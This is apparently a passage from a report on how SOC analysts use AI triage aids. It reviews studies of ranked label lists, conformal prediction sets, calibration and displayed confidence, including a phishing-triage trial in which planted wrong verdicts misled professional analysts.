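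People decided faster with correct advice than when working manually. When the aids were 80% reliable, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with each of the three ranking aids than with the aid that only supplied information. At 60% reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. People may have relied more on the rankings when these were more reliable, as they do with other automation.

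Wrong advice therefore still hurt performance when the display included alternatives. This matters most for the complete ranking, which contained the best pairing even when it put another one on top, so a person could have found the right answer by reading further down. A top-three list in an SOC has the same weakness if analysts look at the first line and ignore the others.

Earlier experiments also found that information works better than recommendations when an aid is imperfect. Crocoll and Coury's participants did better with status information alone than with suggested decisions, according to Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*. When Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions, the pilots did worse with inaccurate information than with no aid, especially when the display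 told them what to do. For Event #66, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the VPN likelihood and the type of provider next to the login times, without proposing a label.

Wrong advice does more harm in some tasks than in others. In a later experiment, in 2014, Rovira and three other colleagues studied the reassignment of surveillance aircraft and similar equipment. According to Mahoney and Houpt's summary, reliable automation improved accuracy when the task was demanding, and imperfect automation did not reduce accuracy below the manual level. Wrong recommendations can therefore mislead people in individual cases without lowering their overall accuracy, if enough of the other recommendations are right. In an SOC, the overall effect depends on which alerts the model gets wrong.

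### When the right label is low on the list or missing

The clearest evidence on list position comes from a study of fingerprint examiners, *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012). Dror, Wertheim and colleagues slipped 3,680 lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each list contained 15 prints that might match one from a crime scene, and the researchers varied the position of the true match. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False matches were more common near the top of the list, and they occurred even when the true match was further down.

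These examiners were experts making the kind of comparison they made every day, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the effect. Examiners compare each print on a fingerprint list with the original separately, whereas all three labels for Event #66 explain the same login records, and an analyst can sometimes rule out several labels with one fact. Reading the whole list should therefore take less effort in an SOC, but analysts still may not read it.

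Choosing from a list can be difficult even for people who do it daily. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used lists of faces from a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who worked with the system performed no better than students, though specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. The task is hard partly because the software picks faces that resemble the applicant, so the wrong ones are easy to mistake for a match. A threat model's top three labels are similarly the ones that fit the alert best, and an analyst may find them harder to tell apart than three random labels.

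A short list can also omit the correct label. Coverage is the share of cases in which the displayed list contains it. High coverage may still conceal a serious problem if the labels that drop off the end are the ones that would change the response. Suppose a model gives another impossible-travel alert these probabilities, and that they are accurate:

| Label | Probability | Response | On a top-3 list? |
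|---|---|---|---|
| VPN use | 40% | Dismiss | Yes |
| Misconfigured tool | 25% | Dismiss | Yes |
| Phone roaming | 20% | Dismiss | Yes |
| Stolen credentials | 15% | Suspend the account | No |

The list contains the right label 85% of the time, which leaves a 15% chance of an attack. At the earlier ten-to-one cost ratio, that chance is within analyst A's range for a quick check, so the SOC would be right to send A the alert. But choosing any of the three labels on the list would mean dismissing the alert.

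Raising k to four solves this case, but it adds a line to every other alert, including those where the model is almost certain. A prediction set avoids that because its length varies with the model's uncertainty. An SOC could also reserve one place on the list for the most probable attack label whenever its probability exceeds the 9.1% threshold for escalation. Here "stolen credentials" would replace "phone roaming". The list would contain the exact label 80% of the time instead of 85%, but it would always contain a label with the right response. None of the experiments above tested such a list, and analysts could start to skip an attack label that appears on many harmless alerts.

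### Letting the analyst add a label

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, give one reason to be cautious about adding a box marked "other" to remedy a missing label. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both could generate options, choose among them and carry out the choice. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

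Choosing from a top-k list means judging labels the model has already produced, while generating an option means thinking of one that is not on the screen. The result is therefore relevant to a list with an "other" box, where the analyst must assess the model's three labels and also search memory for a fourth, but it doesn't count against a list of three labels alone. The penalty for sharing the work may also be smaller in triage than in control tasks, because a login that has already happened has a fixed explanation, whereas an operator's actions change the situation and may soon require new options.

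A button marked "none of these fits" would let the analyst reject all three labels and pass the alert on without having to name the right one. That is probably enough for Tier 1 analysts, who often don't need the exact attack type.

Endsley and Kaber also found that when the computer selected the option, workload fell and people understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. If an SOC introduces suggested labels, analysts might similarly report that the work is easier while their decisions hardly change, so their satisfaction with the tool would be weak evidence that it prevents errors.

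### Wrong verdicts in front of security analysts

In a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats (Help Net Security, *The best defense against AI attacks*, 2026). People who know that AI tools make mistakes can still miss a particular one. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested whether 167 professional analysts would spot such mistakes.

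The analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. A control group of 52 analysts received the emails in random order and worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's triage agent on the same screen as the question, with a written explanation among the files for each email. A further 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but did not know an agent was involved.

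The agent had made no errors on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted errors. In every queue, one malicious email carried the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email the verdict "malicious", each with an explanation supporting the false verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that "malicious" was right 80% of the time and "not malicious" 95%. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying an attack earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless email.

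| Email | Agent's verdict | Error by the analyst | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted) | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | Reported an attack | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | Reported an attack | 54% | 48% |

This trial is probably the source of a claim in the Russian trade press. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, states that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without its advice. In Bono's data, the miss rates were 46% and 17%, a ratio of 2.7, but only for the one in five attacks that the agent had mislabelled. Correct verdicts helped slightly with the other four, so across all five attacks,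 analysts who saw the verdicts missed 0.94 on average, close to the control group's 0.89.

Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts uncritically, since the six-point rise in errors was not statistically significant. But the trial was too small to rule this out. Each person judged only one email of that kind, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The evidence for the 29-point rise in missed attacks is much stronger, with an interval from about 12 to 46 points. Analysts were also being reasonable when they followed "not malicious" verdicts more readily, because they had been told that those verdicts were right 95% of the time.

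Two features of the study's design make the 29-point difference harder to interpret. First, analysts who saw verdicts also got their emails in a different order from the control group. The mislabelled attack was always among their last 20 emails, after a run of mostly real attacks, and some analysts may have relaxed by then. Results from the group that had the same order without verdicts could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono breaks errors down by type of email only for the other two groups. Second, the planted errors differed from natural ones because Bono made them by mislabelling attacks that the agent had recognised. People working alone caught 83% of these attacks, but attacks that actually fool the agent may be harder for people too.

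The table below compares whole workflows, using the same figures and the earlier costs of 10 for a missed attack, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for each email a person checks.

| Who decides | Attacks missed, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 0.9 | 7.1 | 21.0 |
| Analysts who see every verdict | 0.9 | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| Analysts who check only "malicious" verdicts | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16.3 |
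| Agent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Bono recommends automatically closing alerts the agent calls harmless and having people check the rest. At these costs, that is slightly better than having people check everything. Reviewing the 20 "not malicious" verdicts catches about half of the mislabelled attacks, but the added false alarms and time outweigh that benefit. Using the agent alone is better still, because analysts who checked its "malicious" verdicts wrongly cleared 12% of the real attacks, and avoiding half a false alarm doesn't make up for that. This agrees with the earlier result that a quick check is a poor idea for very suspicious alerts.

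The ranking depends on the planted error rate, which Bono set to resemble Microsoft's internal measurements, and on one attack in every five emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The analysts also had more time than many triage queues allow, at roughly two minutes per email. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the figures are plausible only as minutes.)

There is less evidence from daily use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafts a verdict for tickets in a working SOC. The assistant and the analyst gave opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time the assistant drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear mistake by the assistant. In that case, the alert linked to a known malware sample as background documentation, and the assistant treated the sample as if it had been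 found on the computer under investigation.

The paper takes this case as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but a count of disagreements leaves out any wrong draft that an analyst accepted. If the assistant had called an attack benign and the analyst had agreed, as nearly half did with the planted errors in Bono's trial, the case would not have been counted. No analyst overruled a "benign" draft in any of the seven disagreements. Either all the "benign" drafts were correct or the assistant and the analyst both missed some attacks, and the SOC could find out only by having someone re-examine tickets on which the two agreed.

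## Making the list longer when the model is less sure

A prediction set contains one label when the model strongly favours one explanation and several when it does not. The usual way to build such a list is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the model's record on past alerts to decide how improbable a label must be to be left out. An SOC chooses the coverage, which is the share of lists that should contain the correct label, such as 90%. The method achieves this on average, as long as new alerts resemble past ones. It does so even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model needs longer lists.

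### Setting the cut-off from past alerts

The SOC starts with past alerts whose correct labels it knows and which the model did not see in training. Each alert gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model rated the correct label as unlikely. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, give the standard rule for the cut-off. With n past alerts and an error target α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

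⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new alert, the list includes every label whose score, again 1 minus its probability, does not exceed the cut-off.

With 19 past alerts and a 10% error target, the cutoff is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.85, the list shows every label with a probability of at least 15%.

| | Model's probabilities | Labels on the list |
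|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | VPN use 80%, stolen credentials 12%, misconfigured tool 8% | VPN use |
| Alert 2 | VPN use 41%, stolen credentials 33%, misconfigured tool 18%, phone roaming 8% | VPN use, stolen credentials, misconfigured tool |

The new alert's score for its correct label can be ranked together with the 19 old scores. If nothing distinguishes the new alert from the old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The correct label is on the list whenever its score takes one of the first 18 places, which happens 18 times in 20, so the coverage is 90%.

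The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 alerts the SOC might have collected. With only 19, the actual coverage of one cut-off could easily be 83% or 96%. With 1,000 past alerts, it would usually be within a percentage point or two of 90%.

Like a top-k list, a variable-length list may leave out the label that matters most. If the model's probabilities are accurate, Alert 1 has a 12% chance of being an attack, but its list shows only "VPN use".

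### A trial on three everyday tasks

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether prediction sets help people choose. They recruited 450 people online for their main experiment and randomly assigned 50 to each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help. In one task, people named an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. In another, they chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment. In the third, they classified a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as a politician or a sports team.

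Participants had either no help, a top-3 list or a prediction set. Both kinds of list came from the same model, and the researchers set the error target so that the two kinds would have about equal coverage. Participants knew the coverage and could choose labels that were not on the list. The last column gives the advantage of prediction sets over top-3 lists, in standard deviations of participants' accuracy scores.

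| Task | Possible labels | Average length of prediction set | Coverage of sets | Coverage of top-3 lists | Accuracy of model alone | Advantage of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 91.1% | 0.7 |

People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with top-3 lists in all three tasks, even though the sets contained the correct label slightly less often. Compared with no help, the sets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. The top-3 lists also raised accuracy compared with no help, but the difference was not significant for objects.

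Prediction sets made people significantly faster only in the names task. In the emotions task, people without help were the quickest on average. The trial had no time limit, so it doesn't show how people would use prediction sets when they are in a hurry.

The sets helped most when they contained a single label. In a follow-up with another 150 people, Cresswell and colleagues varied the object model and the length of the emotion lists. Switching from an object model that was 61.1% accurate to the one that was 83.3% accurate helped people with prediction sets much more than people with top-3 lists. The better model produced many more single-label sets, while the top-3 lists always had three labels, regardless of the model's confidence. When the emotion lists averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

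A prediction set with only one label acts as a suggestion, so a wrong one could mislead analysts as the false verdicts did in Bono's phishing trial. Longer sets would warn analysts when the model is uncertain, but an alert that the model misclassifies with high confidence would still arrive with one wrong label.

On emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. In the emotions task, it scored 67.2% and people with prediction sets scored 59.1%. Only about 8% of the sets lacked the correct label, so roughly four in five of these people's mistakes occurred when the right answer was on the list, and better coverage would have prevented few mistakes. People beat the model only on objects, where they did so even without help. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across other experiments.

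The trial was more favourable to the lists than an SOC would be. Participants saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn when to trust the lists. The researchers also made every label equally common, whereas harmless alerts far outnumber attacks in most queues. Even so, people given lists tended to do worse than unaided people on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries. The same might happen in an SOC whose model is weak on one type of attack.

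### Long lists and unfamiliar images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 online participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a large catalogue of labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had degraded the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either the model's top label, its top ten labels, a prediction set or no predictions.

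People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the fixed lists on the ordinary photographs, but more accurate on the degraded ones. The sets became much longer on the degraded photographs, so they still usually contained the correct label. Participants said they would pay about the same for each display, so their preferences were a poor guide to which one worked better.

Differences in the lists probably explain much of the disagreement with Cresswell and colleagues, whose prediction sets averaged fewer than three labels. In Zhang and colleagues' test of 25,000 ordinary photographs, 56% of the sets had at most one label, but 17% had more than 15 and 5% had more than 100. The researchers chose many photographs with long sets for the experiment. Their top-ten lists also displayed the model's probabilities and contained the correct label for 97.9% of ordinary photographs, compared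 with a 95% target for the sets.

Cresswell and colleagues' tasks are the closer comparison for choosing from a short list, such as the three explanations of the Seattle and Moscow logins. A model that picks among hundreds of attack techniques could produce lists as unwieldy as Zhang and colleagues' longest, and an analyst with a minute per alert would not have time to read them.

### Forbidding answers outside the list

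Some researchers go further and let people choose only from the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict rule with a lenient one that added an "other" option. Its 2,751 online participants made 194,407 choices about 1,200 noisy images with 16 possible labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time.

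The strict rule produced higher accuracy across the useful range of error targets, even though it guarantees a wrong answer whenever the list omits the right one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that, under the lenient rule, people rarely found the right answer when the list omitted it. They did so less often than they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. This comparison explains only part of the result, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so the strict rule would not have prevented them.

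A restricted list works if it makes the choice easy enough to make up for the cases where the right label is missing. If 90% of lists contain the right label, people must choose correctly from at least 84.4% of those lists to match the 76% accuracy they achieved alone. In the study, people were generally more accurate with shorter lists that still contained the right label, except on easy images.

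The researchers therefore searched for the error target that gave the highest human accuracy, instead of fixing the coverage in advance. Their 120 calibration images allowed at most 120 different cut-offs. The algorithm tries a cut-off from the middle of the remaining range, checks whether the person answers correctly, and infers the result for many other cut-offs. For example, it assumes that somebody who picked the right label from five options would also have picked it from three of those five. This saves many trials, but the algorithm needs the correct answer each time, which an SOC often can't supply.

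### Harm to people who would have been right

Suppose an analyst would have recognised stolen credentials unaided, but has to choose from a list that offers only "VPN use" and "misconfigured tool". *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm, meaning that the system causes an error the person would not have made alone. An increase in average accuracy can hide this harm, since the system may correct more errors than it causes.

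They estimate the harm from cases that people labelled without help. The estimate assumes that a shorter list never misleads somebody who would have been right, provided that it keeps the correct label. Harm then occurs only when the person was right alone and the list omits the correct label. The SOC can count such cases for every possible cut-off before any analyst uses the lists. If k is their number among n past cases, a cut-off meets a harm limit α when

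(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 past alerts and a 1% limit, the lists may omit the correct label for at most one of the alerts that an analyst had labelled correctly.

Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because the same person can't judge the same alert for the first time both with and without a list. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, that people are on average at least as accurate when the list is shorter but still includes the correct label. Experiments can test this assumption, but it yields only an upper and a lower bound on the harm, and these were often far apart.

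When they applied the method to the 2023 data and to an earlier set of answers from 145 people, every cut-off that removed any labels caused some harm. The cut-offs with the highest average accuracy exceeded the 1% limit. An SOC that restricts its analysts would therefore have to choose between getting more labels right overall and losing fewer good judgements.

The measure also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which they are not in triage. An SOC could set a separate limit for attacks, or let analysts escalate an alert whatever the list contains. The SOC would also need a source of correct labels other than its analysts' verdicts. If those verdicts count as the correct labels, the analysts are right by definition, and the measured harm is the share of lists that omit the recorded label.

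### Lists that a person and a model build together

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) let the person propose labels first, rather than choose only from the model's list. The model then removes any it rates as very unlikely and adds others it rates as likely. It uses two cut-offs, usually a lenient one for the person's labels and a stricter one for additions.

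Suppose the analyst proposes "VPN use" and "phone roaming" for Alert 2, and the system keeps proposed labels with a probability of at least 10% and adds other labels with a probability of at least 25%. It keeps "VPN use" (41%), removes "phone roaming" (8%) and adds "stolen credentials" (33%). It leaves out "misconfigured tool" (18%), but would have kept it if the analyst had proposed it.

Noorani and colleagues set the cut-offs by dividing past cases according to whether the person's list contained the correct label, then applying the conformal rule to each group separately. One target limits how often the system removes a correct label, and the other sets how often it must recover a correct label that the person missed. The table gives results for the noisiest images, where the system had to keep at least 95% of the correct labels people proposed and recover at least 30% of those they missed.

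| People's own list | Coverage of people's list | Joint list: coverage and average length | Model's list: coverage and average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 72.5% | 88.2%, 1.36 labels | 88.3%, 1.48 labels |
| Two labels | 80.1% | 90.2%, 1.49 labels | 90.7%, 1.65 labels |

The joint lists contained the correct label much more often than the people's lists and about as often as the model's lists, which were slightly longer. However, no one used the system live. Noorani and colleagues built the people's lists by pooling several participants' earlier answers for each image, and nobody chose a final label from the joint lists. The test therefore measures only the quality of the lists, and Cresswell and colleagues' emotions task shows that people can often choose badly from a good list.

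The collaboration also worked less well with a weaker model, because the joint lists were longer at about the same coverage. In a test with synthetic medical records, where a rule-based system stood in for the doctor, the lists averaged 1.59 labels at 91% coverage with GPT-5 and 2.84 labels at 90% coverage with the older GPT-4o.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, tested a version with 50 people recruited online, who each completed 20 rounds of counting shapes in a cluttered picture. A participant saw the picture for one second and proposed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant with a noisy copy of the picture replied with its own set of numbers. The participant looked again for half a second, revised the range, received a final set from the assistant and gave a final answer.

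People often gave up a correct range when the AI's set omitted the right number. With one version of the system, they did so in 35.3% of these cases, compared with 5.1% when the set included the number. With another version, people who started without the right number found it in 35.8% of cases when the AI's set included it, compared with 6.4% when it did not.

Differences in how hard the pictures were may explain part of these gaps. When the shapes were hard to count, the AI probably omitted the right number more often, and people may also have been less sure of their answers. Comparing versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. People abandoned correct answers more often when the version's target allowed the AI to omit the right number in up to 30% of rounds than when it allowed up to 5%.

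A list can mislead SOC analysts even when they propose labels first and are free to ignore it. An analyst who starts with "stolen credentials" may drop that label after seeing a list that omits it.

### Where the guarantee fails in security

Conformal prediction relies on new alerts resembling old ones, and attackers have a reason to make the alerts they trigger look different. An intruder who learns that the model classifies connections from a certain VPN provider as harmless can connect through that provider. The model might then give "VPN use" a probability of 95%, and the list would contain only that label.

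A deliberate attack is worse than the shift that Zhang and colleagues studied. Blur and snow made their model less certain, so the lists grew longer and usually still contained the correct label. An attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong, which produces a short list without the correct label. Noorani and colleagues didn't test against an attacker either, since their tests with changing data used noisier images and older patients.

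Average coverage can also look good while the lists miss every attack. Suppose 1% of 1,000 alerts are attacks.

| Alerts | Number | Correct label on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 990 | 900 | 91% |
| Attacks | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall, the lists meet the 90% target exactly, but Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage may fall short in particular groups of cases, such as those with long lists. This risk is especially high for rare attacks, because a model has few examples of them to learn from and they hardly affect average coverage.

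If an attack is so new that the catalogue has no label for it, no list can contain the right answer, however low the cut-off. The model may spread its probability over several known labels or assign a high probability to one of them. Analysts who were required to choose from the list would then be unable to report what they found.

### Repairs and longer lists

Each repair adds labels to at least some lists. The table applies four of them to the two example alerts, using invented cut-offs.

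| Setting | Lowest probability a label needs | Alert 1 | Alert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10% error target | 15% | 1 label | 3 labels |
| 5% error target | 7% | 3 labels | 4 labels |
| Separate cut-off for stolen credentials | 3% for that label, 15% for others | 2 labels | 3 labels |
| Cut-off adjusted after five misses in a row | 6% | 3 labels | 4 labels |
| "None of these fits" added | 15% | 1 label and the button | 3 labels and the button |

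The simplest fix is to lower the error target. With 19 past alerts and a 5% target, the cut-off is the largest of the 19 scores, here 0.93, so both lists show every label. But when only 1% of alerts are attacks, a 5% target still allows the lists to miss every attack, so lowering the target is an inefficient way to protect rare classes.

The SOC can handle rare attacks by setting a separate cut-off for each label. For "stolen credentials", it applies the conformal rule only to past alerts for which that was the correct label. If there are 19 such alerts and the 18th smallest score is 0.97, the list includes the label whenever its probability is at least 3%. The list will then include it for 90% of stolen-credential attacks on average, if future attacks resemble past ones.

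The SOC needs at least nine past examples of an attack type for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if that type's label appears on every list. Pooling several attack types gives more examples, but the guarantee then covers attacks on average, and the lists may still miss a rare type.

The downside of a separate cut-off depends on how often harmless alerts reach it. Suppose all ten attacks in the example of 1,000 alerts involve stolen credentials, and the lists now show that label for nine of them. If 40% of the harmless alerts also reach the 3% cut-off, the label appears on another 396 lists. Only about 2% of the alerts that list "stolen credentials" are then real cases, so analysts might start to skip the label.

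An SOC can keep up with changing attacks by recalibrating on recent alerts or by adjusting the cut-off after each case, as Noorani and colleagues' 2025 system does. Applied to a single list with a 10% error target and a step size of 0.02, their rule raises the cut-off score by 0.018 after each list that omits the correct label and lowers it by 0.002 after each list that contains it. These changes balance when one list in ten omits the correct label. Five omissions in a row raise the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.94, which admits labels with a probability as low as 6%.

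The rule controls the long-run error rate even when the data change, but it reacts only after errors have occurred. With these settings, Noorani and colleagues' formula guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 5,100 cases. A rare attack with its own cut-off might never produce that many cases.

It also needs the true label after each case. If an analyst dismisses an intrusion as "VPN use" and nobody discovers the mistake, the system counts the list as having contained the correct label. It then makes future lists slightly stricter, although the list may have helped cause the error. Periodic audits of dismissed alerts would give the rule better data, but would take more of investigators' time.

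To spot new attack types, an SOC can watch for alerts on which no label reaches the cut-off. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all the labels when the list was empty, but an SOC could escalate the alert instead. With a cut-off of 15%, the list can be empty only if there are at least seven labels, because with six or fewer, at least one must have a probability above 16%. The list also won't be empty when the model confidently mistakes a new attack for a familiar one, so the analyst needs a "none of these fits" button and enough evidence on the screen to know when to press it.

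## Showing the model's confidence

A longer prediction set suggests that the model is less sure, but a screen can also show the model's confidence directly, for example as "VPN use, 90%". Analysts can use that figure to decide which labels need a closer look, provided it is accurate. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 alerts it labels with 90% confidence should be labeled correctly.

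| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels marked "90% sure" | 100 | 100 |
| Labels that are right | 90 | 65 |
| Labels that are wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Gap between stated and actual | 0 points | 25 points |

A calibrated model would usually get between 84 and 96 of the 100 right, so bad luck can't explain a result of 65.

A common summary of these gaps is the expected calibration error, which groups alerts by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If the overconfident model also marks 300 labels "60% sure" and 180 of them are right, the gap in that group is zero, and the overall error is (100 × 25 + 300 × 0) / 400, or about 6 percentage points. That looks small even though the model is 25 points off on the alerts that analysts are least likely to check.

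A calibrated confidence figure can also be useless. Microsoft's triage model gets 87% of labels right, so displaying "87%" on every alert would be calibrated on average but would not help analysts find the 13% that are wrong.

### Correcting the scores

Developers usually correct a model's scores after training, using past alerts whose labels they know and which the model has not seen. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve to the results. A common version converts each score p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then applies

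corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The method fits a and b to the past alerts. For the overconfident model, a = 0.12 and b = 0.36 would leave a score of 60% unchanged, lower 90% to 65% and lower 99% to 71%.

Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises, so the curve can otherwise take any shape. The following example has 100 alerts at each score.

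| Raw score | Labels right, out of 100 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 62 | 60% |
| 90% | 58 | 60% |
| 95% | 80 | 80% |

When labels with a raw score of 90% were right less often than those with 80%, isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both their average accuracy. It can fit any rising pattern, but with few past alerts it also fits chance patterns in the data. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it needs fewer examples, but it fits badly when the model's errors don't follow its S-shaped curve. Neither method makes the model better at telling attacks from harmless activity, because both keep the alerts in the same order, apart from ties.

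Both methods also need correct labels, and an SOC often has only its analysts' decisions. Suppose analysts accept 20 of the overconfident model's 35 wrong labels and change none of the 65 right ones. The records would then count 85 labels as right, and the corrected display would read 85% instead of 65%.

### When a calibrated figure misleads

Confidence in the top label is a poor guide to which alerts need checking. Suppose one alert reads "VPN use, 95%", with the remaining 5% for stolen credentials. Another reads "VPN use, 60%", with 39% for a misconfigured tool and 1% for stolen credentials. If the figures are accurate, the first alert is five times as likely to be an attack. Under the ten-to-one weighting used earlier, the first is worth a quick check by analyst A and the second is not. An analyst who checks alerts with low percentages and accepts those with high ones would check the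 second and accept the first. Showing the probability of an attack, 5% and 1%, would avoid this.

Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. If they become rarer but still look the same, the correct probability follows from

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose an SOC calibrates a model on a set in which 20% of alerts are attacks, then uses it on a queue in which 1% are. In the calibration set, an alert marked "80% likely to be an attack" has odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds that an alert is an attack fall from 0.25 in that set to about 0.01 in the queue. The marked alert's odds fall by the same factor, to 0.16, which is a probability of 14%. The SOC should escalate an alert immediately if it is 80% likely to be an attack, but have an analyst check it first if the probability is 14%.

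The formula works only if nothing but the mix of alerts changes. When attackers change their methods, or a company changes its VPN provider, the old relationship between score and outcome may no longer hold. The SOC then needs new labelled alerts. If only 1% of alerts are attacks, it would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen alerts to find 100 attacks.

### An experiment with logic puzzles

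In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI's confidence is a good or a misleading guide to whether it is right. Each of the 184 adults in the study worked on 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. They answered every puzzle alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right for ten of the puzzles.

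Eight of the puzzles count as calibrated because right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. Seven had the reverse pairing and count as miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence. Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. All the advice came with a confidence statement, so the experiment can't show whether an SOC should display confidence at all.

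The experiment also uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense. A model that is right on 90 of 100 alerts marked "90% sure" is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but the experiment would count its ten errors as miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model can still make such errors, so recalibrating a threat model would probably help analysts much less than the 18-point difference suggests.

The results by confidence level are easier to apply. The first row of the table compares the odds that people whose first answer was correct dropped it for wrong advice with the odds that they kept it. The second row compares the odds that people whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice with the odds that they accepted it. In both rows, a higher number is worse.

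| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Rejecting right advice | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 4 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

Showing high confidence made people more likely to follow wrong advice (a commission error). Showing low confidence had an even larger effect in the other direction, making people more likely to ignore advice that would have corrected them. An analyst might likewise ignore "stolen credentials, low confidence" even though a small chance of stolen credentials should prompt a check.

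The puzzles may explain part of these differences. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle had a fixed confidence level. Wrong advice misled people least at medium confidence, which is hard to explain by confidence alone.

People rated confident advice as more useful. Ratings differed by 0.61 points between high-confidence and low-confidence advice, but by only 0.12 between calibrated and miscalibrated advice. An SOC that chose a tool by asking analysts which one they found most helpful might therefore choose one whose displayed confidence is too high.

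Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that people could become more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This could happen when people give good advice too little weight. In triage, though, overstating confidence would also make wrong dismissals, the most harmful errors, more convincing.

### Which percentage to show

A tool can report several correct percentages that mean different things. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three of them in an experiment with 60 university students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated detector searched four drone photographs for a person. A spoken and visual "danger" alert meant the detector had found somebody. Students could check the photographs only by leaving the joystick task.

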